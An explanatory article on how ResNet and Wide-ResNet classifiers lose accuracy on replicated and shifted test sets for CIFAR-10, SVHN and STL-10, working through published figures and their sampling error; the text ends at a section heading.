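# How ResNet and Wide-ResNet Image Classifiers Fail on New and Shifted Images: Evidence from CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10

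## What are CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, and what does an accuracy score on them measure?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers of the past decade are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Researchers compare classifiers on benchmarks, which are public collections of labelled images with a training set for learning and a separate test set for evaluation. A classifier's accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly, and researchers usually summarize its performance with that one figure.

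CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 are small image classification benchmarks with ten classes each. ResNet and Wide-ResNet are two closely related neural network designs. A good deal of the evidence on how classifiers fail comes from these datasets and designs, because the datasets' images are small and training on them takes little compute. However, the images a classifier is used on may differ from those in its test set, and a high test score does not by itself show which images it will get wrong.

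### The three datasets

CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton took them from 80 Million Tiny Images, a much larger collection of thumbnails found through search terms. The official test set holds exactly 1,000 randomly selected images of each class (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*).

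Paid students labelled CIFAR-10. Each student took one class, looked through the images found with that class's search terms, and removed those that did not belong. They also rejected drawings and pictures with no single prominent object, but kept odd viewpoints and partly hidden objects. The truck class contains only big trucks, and neither it nor the automobile class includes pickup trucks. A CIFAR-10 score therefore measures performance on fairly clear cases, because a student who already had the likely label in mind chose to keep each photograph.

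SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits from house-number signs. Netzer, Wang and colleagues (2011) built it from Google Street View photographs of urban areas in various countries, as described in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*. An automatic detector proposed patches that might hold a house number, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, screened and transcribed them. In the version that most classifiers use, each image shows one digit, cropped and resized to 32 by 32 pixels. The original digits range from 9 to 403 pixels in height, with a median of 28, so at least half of them are enlarged, and many are blurred.

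Some SVHN digits are hard for people to read too. Netzer and colleagues estimated human accuracy on the test set at 98.0%, based on a few of their own members reading the digits. They also tried to read digits that their best model had got wrong, and read 82% of those up to 25 pixels high and all of those above 75 pixels correctly.

STL-10 is modelled on CIFAR-10 but has larger images and far fewer labelled ones. According to Stanford University, which hosts it, the dataset is meant for methods that learn first from many unlabelled images and then from a few labelled ones. git-disl's *stl10 datset*, a summary page on GitHub, lists the classes and gives ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as the source of the images. Nine of the ten classes match CIFAR-10's (with "car" for "automobile"), and monkey replaces frog. The unlabelled images also include bears, rabbits, trains and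 buses, which belong to none of the ten classes.

| Dataset | Content | Image size (pixels) | Labelled training images | Test images | Further images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 32 × 32 | 50,000 | 10,000 | none |
| SVHN | digits 0 to 9 | 32 × 32 | 73,257 | 26,032 | 531,131 labelled, somewhat easier |
| STL-10 | animals and vehicles | 96 × 96 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 100,000 unlabelled |

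Accuracy depends heavily on the number of training labels. *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Coates, Lee and Ng, 2011), which introduced STL-10, tested the same simple system on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10 pictures shrunk to CIFAR-10's size. The system reached 77.9% on CIFAR-10 and 51.5% on STL-10, where each training run used only 100 labelled images per class. The paper attributes the gap to the small labelled sets. Because accuracy depends on the model, its training data and the test set, a low score on STL-10 does not mean that its pictures are harder to recognise.

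### ResNet and Wide-ResNet

Networks for images consist mainly of convolutional layers. Each one slides small filters across its input and produces a stack of new images, called channels, that record where each filter responded. A network's depth is its number of layers, and its width is the number of channels per layer. Training adjusts the numbers in the filters, which are called the network's weights or parameters.

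*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) found that adding layers to a network can make it less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a plain network of 56 layers ended with a higher error than one of 20 layers, even on the training images, so memorisation of the training examples does not explain the gap. In principle, the 56-layer network could always match the smaller one by copying its 20 layers and having the other 36 pass their input through unchanged, but ordinary training did not find a solution that good.

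Their remedy was the skip connection, which defines the residual network, or ResNet. A ResNet groups its layers into blocks of two or three and adds each block's input, x, to the output of the block's layers. If the ideal block would compute some function H(x), its layers need to learn only the difference, F(x) = H(x) − x, because the block outputs F(x) + x. To pass its input through unchanged, a block only has to push its weights towards zero, which is easier than learning to copy the input with several filters. The addition needs no extra parameters unless the number of channels changes and the designer chooses to match the two sides with a small set of extra weights.

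On ImageNet, going from 18 to 34 layers raised the error of plain networks from 27.94% to 28.54%. In networks with skip connections, which had as many parameters as the plain networks of the same depth, the added layers cut the error from 27.88% to 25.03%. The number in a name such as ResNet-18 counts the layers that have weights.

Skip connections made very deep networks trainable, and for a while designers built them thin and deep, with up to a thousand layers. In *Wide Residual Networks*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) argued that the extra depth was not worthwhile, because each further fraction of a percent in accuracy required nearly twice as many layers. They kept the skip connections, used fewer layers, and multiplied the number of channels by a widening factor k, where k = 1 gives the original thin design. WRN-n-k denotes a network with n convolutional layers and widening factor k.

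WRN-28-10 has 28 convolutional layers and ten times the usual width. Its layers fall into three groups of blocks, which process the image at 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 pixels and have 160, 320 and 640 channels instead of 16, 32 and 64. According to *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (2019), the depth is four more than six times the number of blocks per group, so WRN-28-10 has four blocks per group. Those twelve blocks have two convolutions each, 24 in all. The other four are the opening layer and three small convolutions on the skip paths where the width changes.

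A Wide-ResNet's parameter count grows with the square of its widening factor, k. Zagoruyko and Komodakis found that raising k from 1 to 8 in a 40-layer network cut its CIFAR-10 error from 6.85% to 4.66%, but increased its parameters from 0.6 million to 35.7 million. WRN-28-10, with 36.5 million parameters, had an error of 4.17%. In a like-for-like comparison, its error was 0.92 percentage points lower than that of a thin 1,001-layer network.

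### Confidence, failures and faults

The last layer of such a network produces one number, or score, for each class. The softmax function turns the ten scores into class probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all ten, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The network's prediction is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. If the output for a picture is 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 spread over the rest, the prediction is "cat" with a confidence of 0.70. This calculation does not guarantee that predictions made with a confidence of 0.70 are right 70% of the time.

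A failure is an image whose predicted class differs from its correct label. *TestRank* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses this definition in its method for finding failures among unlabelled images. The failure rate is the share of a set of images that the model gets wrong, or one minus its accuracy on that set. Both depend on the labels, and in these datasets the "correct" label is the one that students or online workers assigned.

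A failure rate is also an average, so models with the same rate can fail in very different ways. The CIFAR-10 test set has equal numbers of images in each of its ten classes, so a model that got every truck wrong and everything else right would score 90%. A model that misclassified 10% of the images in every class would also score 90%, but it would need quite different repairs.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, define a fault as the root cause of wrong predictions, and note that several wrong predictions can share one fault. For example, Li and colleagues deliberately trained some of their models on unbalanced sets of images, and many of one such model's errors fell in two classes that had too few training images. Those errors may come from two faults, or from one if the unbalanced sampling itself counts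 as the cause.

Failures can be counted directly once the inputs are labelled, but the number of faults has to be inferred. Zhang and colleagues estimate it by describing each misclassified input with numerical features, compressing those features, and grouping the inputs that end up close together. They count each group as one fault. This assumes that inputs with similar extracted features were misclassified for the same reason, and the count can change with the grouping procedure.

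### How certain a score is

A test set is a sample, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. If a model fails on a share p of all images of a certain kind, and the test set holds n of them picked at random, the number of failures has the same distribution as the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The measured failure rate varies around p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and in about 95% of samples it is within two standard errors of p.

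This sampling error matters for Li and colleagues' results. They tested three ResNet-34 models on a held-out set (labelled images kept out of training) of only 500 STL-10 pictures, and the accuracies were 54.8%, 54.0% and 53.6%. For a failure rate of 45% on 500 images, the standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 500) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points, so the true failure rate could easily lie between about 41% and 49%.

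The best and worst of the three models differ by 1.2 points, or six of the 500 pictures. All three classified the same pictures, so the gap depends only on those that the best model got right and the worst got wrong, or the reverse. If there were 100 of these, the gap would have a standard error of √100 / 500, or 2 points, and the ranking of the models would mean very little.

The full CIFAR-10 test set gives a much more precise estimate. For a failure rate of 5% on 10,000 images, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000) = 0.0022, or 0.22 points, and the 95% range runs from about 4.6% to 5.4%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many images. Even 10,000 images are too few for some published comparisons. Zagoruyko and Komodakis report an error of 4.17% for WRN-28-10 and 4.33% for the wider WRN-28-12. The difference is 16 images, which is less than one standard error of either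 score.

They also brought the error on SVHN down to 1.64% with a 16-layer network, below the 2% that Netzer and colleagues had estimated for human readers. On 26,032 digits, the standard error of that score is under 0.1 percentage points. The score is per digit, though, and a house number is wrong if any of its digits is. If errors on different digits were independent, a network with that error would read a four-digit number correctly about 94% of the time.

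Those figures date from 2016. The best networks now label about 99% of the test images correctly on all three benchmarks, after pretraining on far larger image collections in the case of CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Scores that high make networks hard to compare, because 99% on CIFAR-10 means 100 errors, with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. STL-10 scores need extra care because the images come from ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may already have been trained on some of the test images.

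### When the images change

The formula for the standard error assumes that the test images are a random sample of the images the model will later classify. A systematic difference between a model's training images and the images it later classifies is called a distribution shift, and a larger test set of the old kind does not reveal its effect. Zhang and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right label for any given input stays the same, from label shift, in which some classes become more or less common. *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (Xiao, Zenn and Bamler, 2023) found a mild shift within the benchmark itself, between SVHN's official training and test sets, with little effect on classification.

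Four kinds of change matter most for the classifiers described here:

- **New images from the same source:** someone repeats the original collection procedure as closely as possible, for instance by picking fresh CIFAR-10 images from 80 Million Tiny Images.
- **Images from another source:** the classes stay the same but the pictures come from elsewhere, as when a network trained on CIFAR-10 has to classify STL-10's cats and ships.
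- **Corruption:** noise, blur, fog or some other artificial change damages an image and leaves its correct label as it was.
- **New classes:** the picture shows something outside the model's list, such as an STL-10 monkey given to a CIFAR-10 network, so that every possible answer is a failure.

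## How much accuracy is lost on new images collected in the same way as CIFAR-10?

An ordinary ResNet that labels about 93% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly gets about 85% right on new images from the same source, and WRN-28-10 drops from 95.9% to 89.7%. These figures come from CIFAR-10.1, about 2,000 images that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected for *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) by repeating the steps used to create CIFAR-10. Researchers had by then compared models on the same 10,000 test images for almost ten years, and nobody knew how much of the progress would carry over to new images.

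### Building CIFAR-10.1

80 Million Tiny Images groups its pictures under about 75,000 search keywords. Every CIFAR-10 image has an exact copy there, so Recht and colleagues could look up each one's keyword. They kept the 25 most common keywords in each class, which together cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10. This step matters because the classes are odd mixtures. The most common airplane keyword is "stealth bomber", and the pictures under "fire truck" are mostly red. A new set full of airliners would have tested the classifiers on a different mix of images.

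Two authors then divided the work as the CIFAR-10 team had. One acted as the student labellers, looking through the CIFAR-10 images for each keyword and then picking about 9,000 new candidates in all, following the original instruction sheet. The other reviewed the candidates and threw out any that seemed unclear or broke the instructions. They drew a random sample from the rest, with the same mix of keywords as CIFAR-10, and removed near-copies of other images in the sample or in CIFAR-10. They ran no classifier until the set was complete, so no model's errors could influence the choice of images.

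The new test set is deliberately small because some keywords had few good pictures left, and a larger set would have made doubtful ones harder to avoid. The first version used to evaluate classifiers has 2,021 images, as *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) notes, and only 8% of them are ships. A second version has exactly 200 images per class. Most models score a few tenths of a percentage point higher on it, so the shortage of ships explains very little of the accuracy drop.

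### Accuracy and failure rates on the new images

The team ran about 30 published classifiers on the new images, using code released by other researchers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) added newer networks and repeated the exercise for ImageNet. The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies for seven models and the failure rates calculated from them.

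| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Gap (points) | Original failure rate | New failure rate | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best model) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1.6% | 4.5% | 2.8 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 4.1 | 2.9% | 7.0% | 2.4 |
| WRN-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 4.1% | 10.3% | 2.5 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 6.5% | 14.8% | 2.3 |
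| VGG-15 (no skip connections) | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 7.0% | 15.1% | 2.2 |
| Early convolutional network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 11.5% | 22.5% | 2.0 |
| Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 14.4% | 26.9% | 1.9 |

The better models lose fewer percentage points of accuracy on the new images, but their failure rates rise by as large a factor as those of the weaker models, if anything a larger one (last column). WRN-28-10, for example, gets one image in 24 wrong on the original test set and one in ten wrong on the new images.

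Both patterns follow from the straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted to their results:

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

Rewritten for failure rates, the same line is

new failure rate = 3.7% + 1.69 × original failure rate

As the original failure rate falls, the gap in percentage points shrinks, but the ratio of the new failure rate to the original one grows because the line includes a fixed 3.7%. The line cannot hold up to perfect accuracy, since it would give a perfect model a failure rate of 3.7%. It already overestimates the failure rate of the best network, which failed on 4.5% of the new images, compared with the 6.4% given by the line.

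Extra depth barely improved ResNet accuracy on the new images. In the 2018 results, going from 32 to 110 layers raised accuracy from 92.5% to 93.5% on the original test set and from 84.9% to 85.2% on the new one, where the gain amounts to about six more images classified correctly. The wider but shallower WRN-28-10 was 4.5 points more accurate than ResNet-110 on the new images and 2.4 points more accurate on the original ones.

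### Where the drop could come from

Write F(S) for a model's failure rate on the original test set S, and F(D) for its failure rate on the whole population of images, D, from which S is a sample. S′ and D′ are the new test set and its population. Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two measured failure rates into three parts. With the signs arranged so that a loss of accuracy is positive, the split is

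F(S′) − F(S) = [F(D) − F(S)] + [F(D′) − F(D)] + [F(S′) − F(D′)]

F(D) − F(S) is the adaptivity gap. It is positive if choosing models by their scores on S has produced models that do better on those 10,000 images than on CIFAR-10-like images in general. F(D′) − F(D) is the distribution gap, the effect of any systematic difference between the two collections. F(S′) − F(D′) is the generalization gap. Here it is only the sampling error of the new set, because no one had tuned a model on it.

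Sampling error is far too small to explain the drop. For WRN-28-10, the standard error is √(0.103 × 0.897 / 2,021), or 0.7 points, on the new set and 0.2 points on the original one. The 6.2-point drop is almost nine times the combined standard error. Every other model also lost accuracy, which chance would not explain either.

The adaptivity gap was the main suspected cause of the accuracy loss in 2018. Researchers routinely chose network designs and hyperparameters (settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate) by their score on the CIFAR-10 test set. Part of a chosen model's lead may therefore come from luck on those images, and luck should account for more of the lead in later models, which went through more rounds of selection. The part due to luck would disappear on new images, so later models would gain less on the new test set than on the old one, giving a slope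 below 1, and some would fall behind older models.

Recht and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on the original test set generally lost less accuracy on the new one. Each additional point on the original set corresponded to about 1.69 points on the new set (95% interval 1.63 to 1.76). Among the 30 models in the 2018 report, none moved more than four places in the ranking. Some recent refinements improved accuracy more on the new set than on the original. Cutout, which blanks out a square of each training picture, added about 1 point to WRN-28-10's accuracy on the original test set and 2.2 points on the new one.

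The paper acknowledges a weakness in this argument. If reusing the test set had inflated every model's original accuracy by about the same number of points, the slope and the ranking would be the same. The slope is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because a model that fails more often has more room to improve. Mild inflation of the newer models' original scores is one thing that could make the ratio of failure rates rise towards the top of the table.

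A cross-validation experiment in the same study is better evidence on this point. The team divided the 50,000 training images into five parts, trained on four parts plus the original test set, and tested on the remaining part. The official test images were selected at random, so each part is a comparable sample, but none had been the public test set. WRN-28-10 scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the five parts and 95.7% on the original test set. If its score had depended on quirks of the official test images, it should have done worse on the five parts. The check is imperfect because researchers often tune on some of the training images, but it makes an adaptivity gap of even one point unlikely.

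It is less clear why reusing the test set so often did so little harm. One possible reason, suggested in the 2019 study, is that standard training produces rather similar networks, so researchers never had many different models to choose from. Consistent with this, the convolutional networks shared many of their errors on CIFAR-10. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) still attributes the drops on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet largely to distribution shift. It also describes a 2021 experiment in which Picard trained with up to 10,000 random seeds (starting points for the random choices in training) and easily found seeds with unusually good scores. Picking the best of many runs can therefore inflate an individual result, even if the field as a whole has not overfitted.

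### Near-copies of training images in the test set

An original score can also be too high if the test set contains images that almost match ones in the training set. Recht and colleagues judged about 800 of the 10,000 test images to be near-duplicates of training images, meaning they show the same object in the same pose with at most a change of colour, zoom or position. Most classifiers got 99% to 100% of these right.

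They then calculated how much the near-duplicates could raise the score. If a model with 93% accuracy classifies all of them correctly, its accuracy a on the other 92% of the images satisfies 0.93 = 0.92a + 0.08 × 1, which gives a = 92.4%. The near-duplicates therefore add 0.6 points to the score, while the drop in accuracy on the new images is 8 points or more.

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, tested this by replacing the duplicates with new images from Tiny Images, and called the result ciFAIR. To find the duplicates, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used its internal features to match each test image with the most similar training image. One person then inspected the pairs in order of similarity. With this stricter search, they found 286 test images with a duplicate in the training set and 39 with a duplicate in the test set, 3.25% in all. ResNet-110 made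 no errors on the 286 with a training duplicate. On ciFAIR, the error rate of ResNet-110 rose from 5.26% to 5.77%, and that of WRN-28-10 from 3.89% to 4.25%. The average rise over six networks was 0.41 percentage points.

These rises are small, but they are larger than the removal of easy duplicates can explain. WRN-28-10 made 36 more errors on ciFAIR than on the original test set. The two sets differ in only 325 pictures, so the network must have got at least 36 of the replacements wrong, or 11%. The same calculation for ResNet-110 gives at least 51 errors, or 16%. Those rates are very close to the 10.3% and 14.8% on CIFAR-10.1, although Barz and Denzler worked separately and took care to avoid any shift. Both teams returned to the same source and followed the same labelling instructions, and these networks' error rates on the new pictures were more than double those on the originals.

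### Are the new images harder?

That leaves the distribution gap. If the new images are harder, people can't easily see the difference. The 2018 study examined the new images that every model misclassified and found all of them recognisable.

Nine graduate students at Berkeley later labelled roughly the hardest 5% of each set, meaning the images that the fewest models had classified correctly. They saw 500 original images and 115 new ones in random order, and averaged about 77% on the original images and 78% on the new ones. Four did better on the original set and five on the new. This counts against the idea that CIFAR-10.1 contains many mislabelled or unreadable images, since such images would be concentrated among the hardest. The test was small, though, and left out many of the images that models got wrong. WRN-28-10 misclassified about 208 of the new images, at least 93 of which the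 students never labelled.

The team also checked whether the new images differed from the original test images. They trained ResNets to tell the two sets apart, and the best was right 53.1% of the time on 800 images, hardly better than guessing. They also retrained a VGG network with about 1,000 of the new images added to the training set, which raised its accuracy by at most half a point. They took both results as a sign that there was no large shift between the two sets.

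But a classifier can lose six points of accuracy to a shift that a discriminator detects only slightly better than chance. Suppose someone labels an image "new" whenever WRN-28-10 misclassifies it and "original" otherwise. On an equal mix of the two sets, this rule would be right for 10.3% of the new images and 95.9% of the original ones, or 53.1% on average. Tests that pool evidence from several images at a time do better than the ResNets did. *CADet* (2022) reports that such tests separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-10.1 and concludes that the two sets have different distributions.

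The ImageNet half of the 2019 study provides the best evidence on what the difference might be. Recht and colleagues showed each candidate picture to at least ten Mechanical Turk workers, who selected the pictures that belonged to a given class. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it, a rough measure of how clearly it shows its class. They then built three test sets from the same pool of candidates and removed wrongly labelled pictures from each by hand.

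| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy against the original ImageNet set |
|---|---|---|
| Match the selection frequencies of the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten images with the highest frequency in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of selection rule changes accuracy by about 14 points, although every image is correctly labelled and comes from the same source. The drop disappears with the clearest images. The result in the first row is puzzling. The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment, so the matched set looked slightly easier, yet accuracy on it was almost 12 points lower.

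*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces most of this drop to noise in the selection frequencies. The paper compares the problem to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of coins that always land heads. If every coin is flipped ten times, about one in a thousand fair coins will land heads each time and so match the trick coins. When those fair coins are flipped again, only about half will land heads. In the same way, a mediocre picture that ten workers happened to select enters the new test set as the match for a clear one.

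In a simplified version of their model, the new set is a mixture of images like the originals and images like the unfiltered pool. The share like the originals is n/(n + α + β), where n is the number of workers per image and α and β describe the spread of quality in the pool. If α = β = 2, images like the unfiltered pool make up 29% of the new set with ten workers per image and 9% with forty.

Engstrom and colleagues checked this by showing each image to 40 workers. The original images now had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the replicated ones 80.7%, so the replicated set was harder after all. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the 11.7-point ImageNet drop remained unexplained. The correction also lowered the slope between original and new accuracy from 1.13 to 1.01 (± 0.09), so a one-point gain on the original ImageNet test set corresponds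 to a gain of about one point on the new one. This still gives no sign of overfitting, but it is weaker evidence against it than a slope clearly above 1.

These numbers don't transfer directly to CIFAR-10.1, because two people chose its pictures by eye and nobody measured selection frequencies. The same mechanism probably applies, though. Tiny Images contains many poor matches for its keywords, and the CIFAR-10 team had already taken 60,000 good ones. People who choose from the remaining pictures and sometimes judge them too generously will tend to pick ones slightly less clear than the originals. It is unknown how much of the 6 to 8 points this explains.

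### CIFAR-10.2 and newer models

In 2020 Shangyun Lu, Ludwig Schmidt and five others built a second replication, CIFAR-10.2. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), they again followed the original procedure with pictures from Tiny Images but used different annotators. The set has 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images. Accuracy also fell on this set, by about 10 points according to *Deephys* (2023), which presents a tool for inspecting individual units in a network. *Deephys* also finds many mislabelled and difficult images in CIFAR-10.2. Labelling errors therefore probably account for part of that loss, and CIFAR-10.1, which two authors checked picture by picture, is a more reliable guide to the networks' own mistakes.

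The classifiers in these studies learned from CIFAR-10's own training images. In *From Text Decisions to Pixels* (September 2026), Zhou, Yang and Zhao instead tested several models pretrained on other data, using the class-balanced version of CIFAR-10.1. These included Qwen3.5, which takes images and text, in sizes of roughly 2 and 4 billion parameters. They also included two older image networks, CLIP, which matches pictures to captions, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels. A probe is a simple classifier fitted to the features of such a network, here with 64 labelled images per class.

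| Model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10.1 accuracy | Gap (points) | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, no CIFAR-10 labels | 96.0% | 93.2% | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no CIFAR-10 labels | 96.9% | 94.3% | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, adapted with 64 images per class | 97.0% | 95.1% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| CLIP, no CIFAR-10 labels | 90.1% | 84.5% | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| CLIP probe | 93.4% | 88.8% | 4.6 | 1.7 |
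| DINOv2 probe | 97.6% | 93.8% | 3.9 | 2.6 |

Most of these models lose less accuracy on the new images than the 2018 networks did. The unadapted Qwen3.5-2B is about as accurate as WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, but it misclassifies 6.8% of the new images, while WRN-28-10 misclassified 9.9% of a balanced set. The ranking also changes more between the two test sets than it did among networks trained from scratch. The DINOv2 probe is best on CIFAR-10 and third on CIFAR-10.1, although its half-point gap from the larger Qwen model could be chance.

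The models in the table that used no CIFAR-10 labels still lost between 2.6 and 5.6 points. They were not fitted to the CIFAR-10 training set, so neither its near-duplicates of test images nor years of tuning on the test set should have helped them much. Their losses are consistent with the new images being harder, although Zhou and colleagues could not rule out that the test images were in the models' pretraining data.

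## How much does the measured failure rate on SVHN and STL-10 depend on which images are held out?

On SVHN, the choice of held-out images can halve the measured failure rate. On STL-10, it changed the rate by up to six percentage points, most of which could be due to chance. How a network is trained affects the STL-10 rate much more. The best worked example is the TestRank study by Li and colleagues, who held out images differently for each dataset.

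### The data splits

Li and colleagues wanted to imitate a company in which one team trains a classifier and another tests it on a large supply of unlabelled images. They therefore re-split each dataset, and did not always keep the official division between training and test images.

| Dataset | Network | Training team | Testing team, labelled | Testing team, unlabelled pool | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
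| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 20,000 | 8,000 | 31,000 | 1,000 |
| SVHN | Wide-ResNet | 50,000 | 10,000 | 39,000 | the extra set, 531,131 |
| STL-10 | ResNet-34 | 5,000 | 1,500 | 6,000 | 500 |

Each dataset had three models, each trained on a different random subset of the training team's images. Model A's subset was balanced across classes, while those of models B and C were not. The models are weak for these benchmarks. On the held-out sets, the CIFAR-10 models scored 70.1%, 66.4% and 68.3%, and the SVHN models scored 94.2%, 92.5% and 81.6%.

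The paper's random-selection baseline gives an estimate of the failure rate on the unlabelled pool. For labelling budgets smaller than the number of failures in the pool, the paper scores a selection method by the share of its selected images that are failures, averaged over budgets. If the pool's failure rate is p, then b randomly chosen images contain bp failures on average, so the expected score is p at every such budget. The "Random" score of 10.16 for SVHN model A therefore corresponds to a pool failure rate of about 10.2%.

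### Held-out and pool failure rates

The comparison below is a calculation from the paper's tables, not a result that Li and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Model | Held-out failure rate | Pool failure rate | Pool minus held-out (points) | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | A | 5.8% | 10.2% | +4.4 | 0.7 |
| SVHN | B | 7.5% | 11.9% | +4.4 | 0.7 |
| SVHN | C | 18.4% | 23.4% | +5.0 | 0.6 |
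| CIFAR-10 | A | 29.9% | 30.2% | +0.3 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | B | 33.6% | 34.2% | +0.6 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | C | 31.7% | 34.3% | +2.6 | 1.6 |
| STL-10 | A | 45.2% | 39.3% | −5.9 | 2.6 |
| STL-10 | B | 46.0% | 42.6% | −3.4 | 2.6 |
| STL-10 | C | 46.4% | 46.1% | −0.3 | 2.6 |

The last column combines the sampling error of the held-out set with that of the "Random" score. The estimate of the second error assumes that the score comes from one random ordering of the pool, which gives the score a variance of about 2p(1 − p)/N, where N is the number of failures in the pool.

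The CIFAR-10 gaps are all within two standard errors, as expected, because CIFAR-10's official test images were selected at random and the two sets should be alike. The held-out set still gave a misleading ranking. Model B looked 1.9 points worse than model C on the 1,000 held-out images, but they were equally bad on the pool.

On STL-10, only model A's gap exceeds two standard errors, and one such gap among six comparisons is not very surprising. The paper's appendix adds six ShuffleNet and MobileNet models, which are small networks meant for phones. All nine STL-10 models did worse on the held-out images than on the pool, by 3.1 points on average. Because the models apparently shared the same 500 held-out images, these results are closer to one measurement than to nine. A gap of 3.1 points is about 1.4 standard errors for a set of that size, so the held-out images were probably slightly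 harder than the pool by chance.

A small held-out set can also make a real difference between models hard to detect. Model C was 6.8 points worse than model A on the pool but only 1.2 points worse on the 500 held-out images, which therefore showed little of the damage done by unbalanced training. Using the official STL-10 test set of 8,000 images would have cut the standard error to a quarter.

The SVHN gaps are more than six times their standard errors, so chance cannot explain them. The pattern is even clearer in the six appendix models, whose failure rates on the held-out digits were 49% to 51% of their rates on the pool. The best ShuffleNet, for example, failed on 3.1% of the held-out digits and 6.1% of the pool. Based on Wide-ResNet model A's held-out score, a tester would expect about 2,260 failures among the 39,000 pool images, but there were about 3,960.

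### Why SVHN's extra digits are easier

The extra set contains easier digits because of how Netzer and colleagues used the confidence score that their house-number detector gave each patch. For the training and test sets, they accepted patches with low scores to avoid favouring signs that were easy to detect. As a result, 99% of the patches that workers looked at contained no house number.

Labelling half a million more digits at the lower detector threshold would have been very wasteful, so Netzer and colleagues raised the threshold for the extra set. This made the accepted patches about five times as likely to contain a house number, but it also lost about half of the house numbers that the lower threshold would have found. The lost signs were ones that the detector scored lower, and these tend to be harder to read. Netzer and colleagues describe the extra set as easier than the training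 and test sets, and they offered it as additional training data.

If the extra set represents the easier half of the house numbers and the pool represents both halves equally, Model A's failure rates of 5.8% on the extra set and 10.2% on the pool imply a rate of roughly 2 × 10.2 − 5.8 = 14.6% on the lost, harder half. Under the same assumptions, the ShuffleNet and MobileNet models would fail about three times as often on the harder half as on the easier one.

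Which of the two rates applies depends on how the classifier is used. In Google's system, a detector finds the house numbers and passes them to the digit classifier. The extra set would give a better estimate of the classifier's failure rate if the detector were strict, and the pool would if it were lenient. Neither set covers signs that the detector missed.

### SVHN's training and test sets

The official training and test sets differ too, although Netzer and colleagues collected both with the low threshold. Xiao and colleagues measured the difference with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images through the features that a network trained on ImageNet computes from them. If the features have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, then

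FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Similar sets have a low FID. Two separate samples of 10,000 SVHN training images had an FID of 3.3, but a training sample and a test sample had an FID of 16.7. On CIFAR-10, both comparisons gave 5.2. When the team mixed SVHN's two sets and divided them again at random, the FID between training and test samples fell to 3.3.

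To check the effect on classification, they trained ResNet-18 classifiers on the original split and on the remixed one, with five random seeds. The test loss, which is lower when a classifier gives the correct digit a higher probability, was similar for both. This rules out a large effect, but perhaps not one of a few tenths of a point, because training lasted only 14 passes through the data.

Generative models, which learn how probable each image is, were affected much more. Some gave the test images a higher probability than the training images. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the test set covers only some of the kinds of image in the training set and has a larger share of easy ones.

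A high FID is therefore a poor guide to how many more images a classifier will get wrong. The make-up of the SVHN pool, roughly half official test images and half unused training images, also probably matters little for the gap of 4 to 5 points, which comes mainly from the extra set.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels in SVHN

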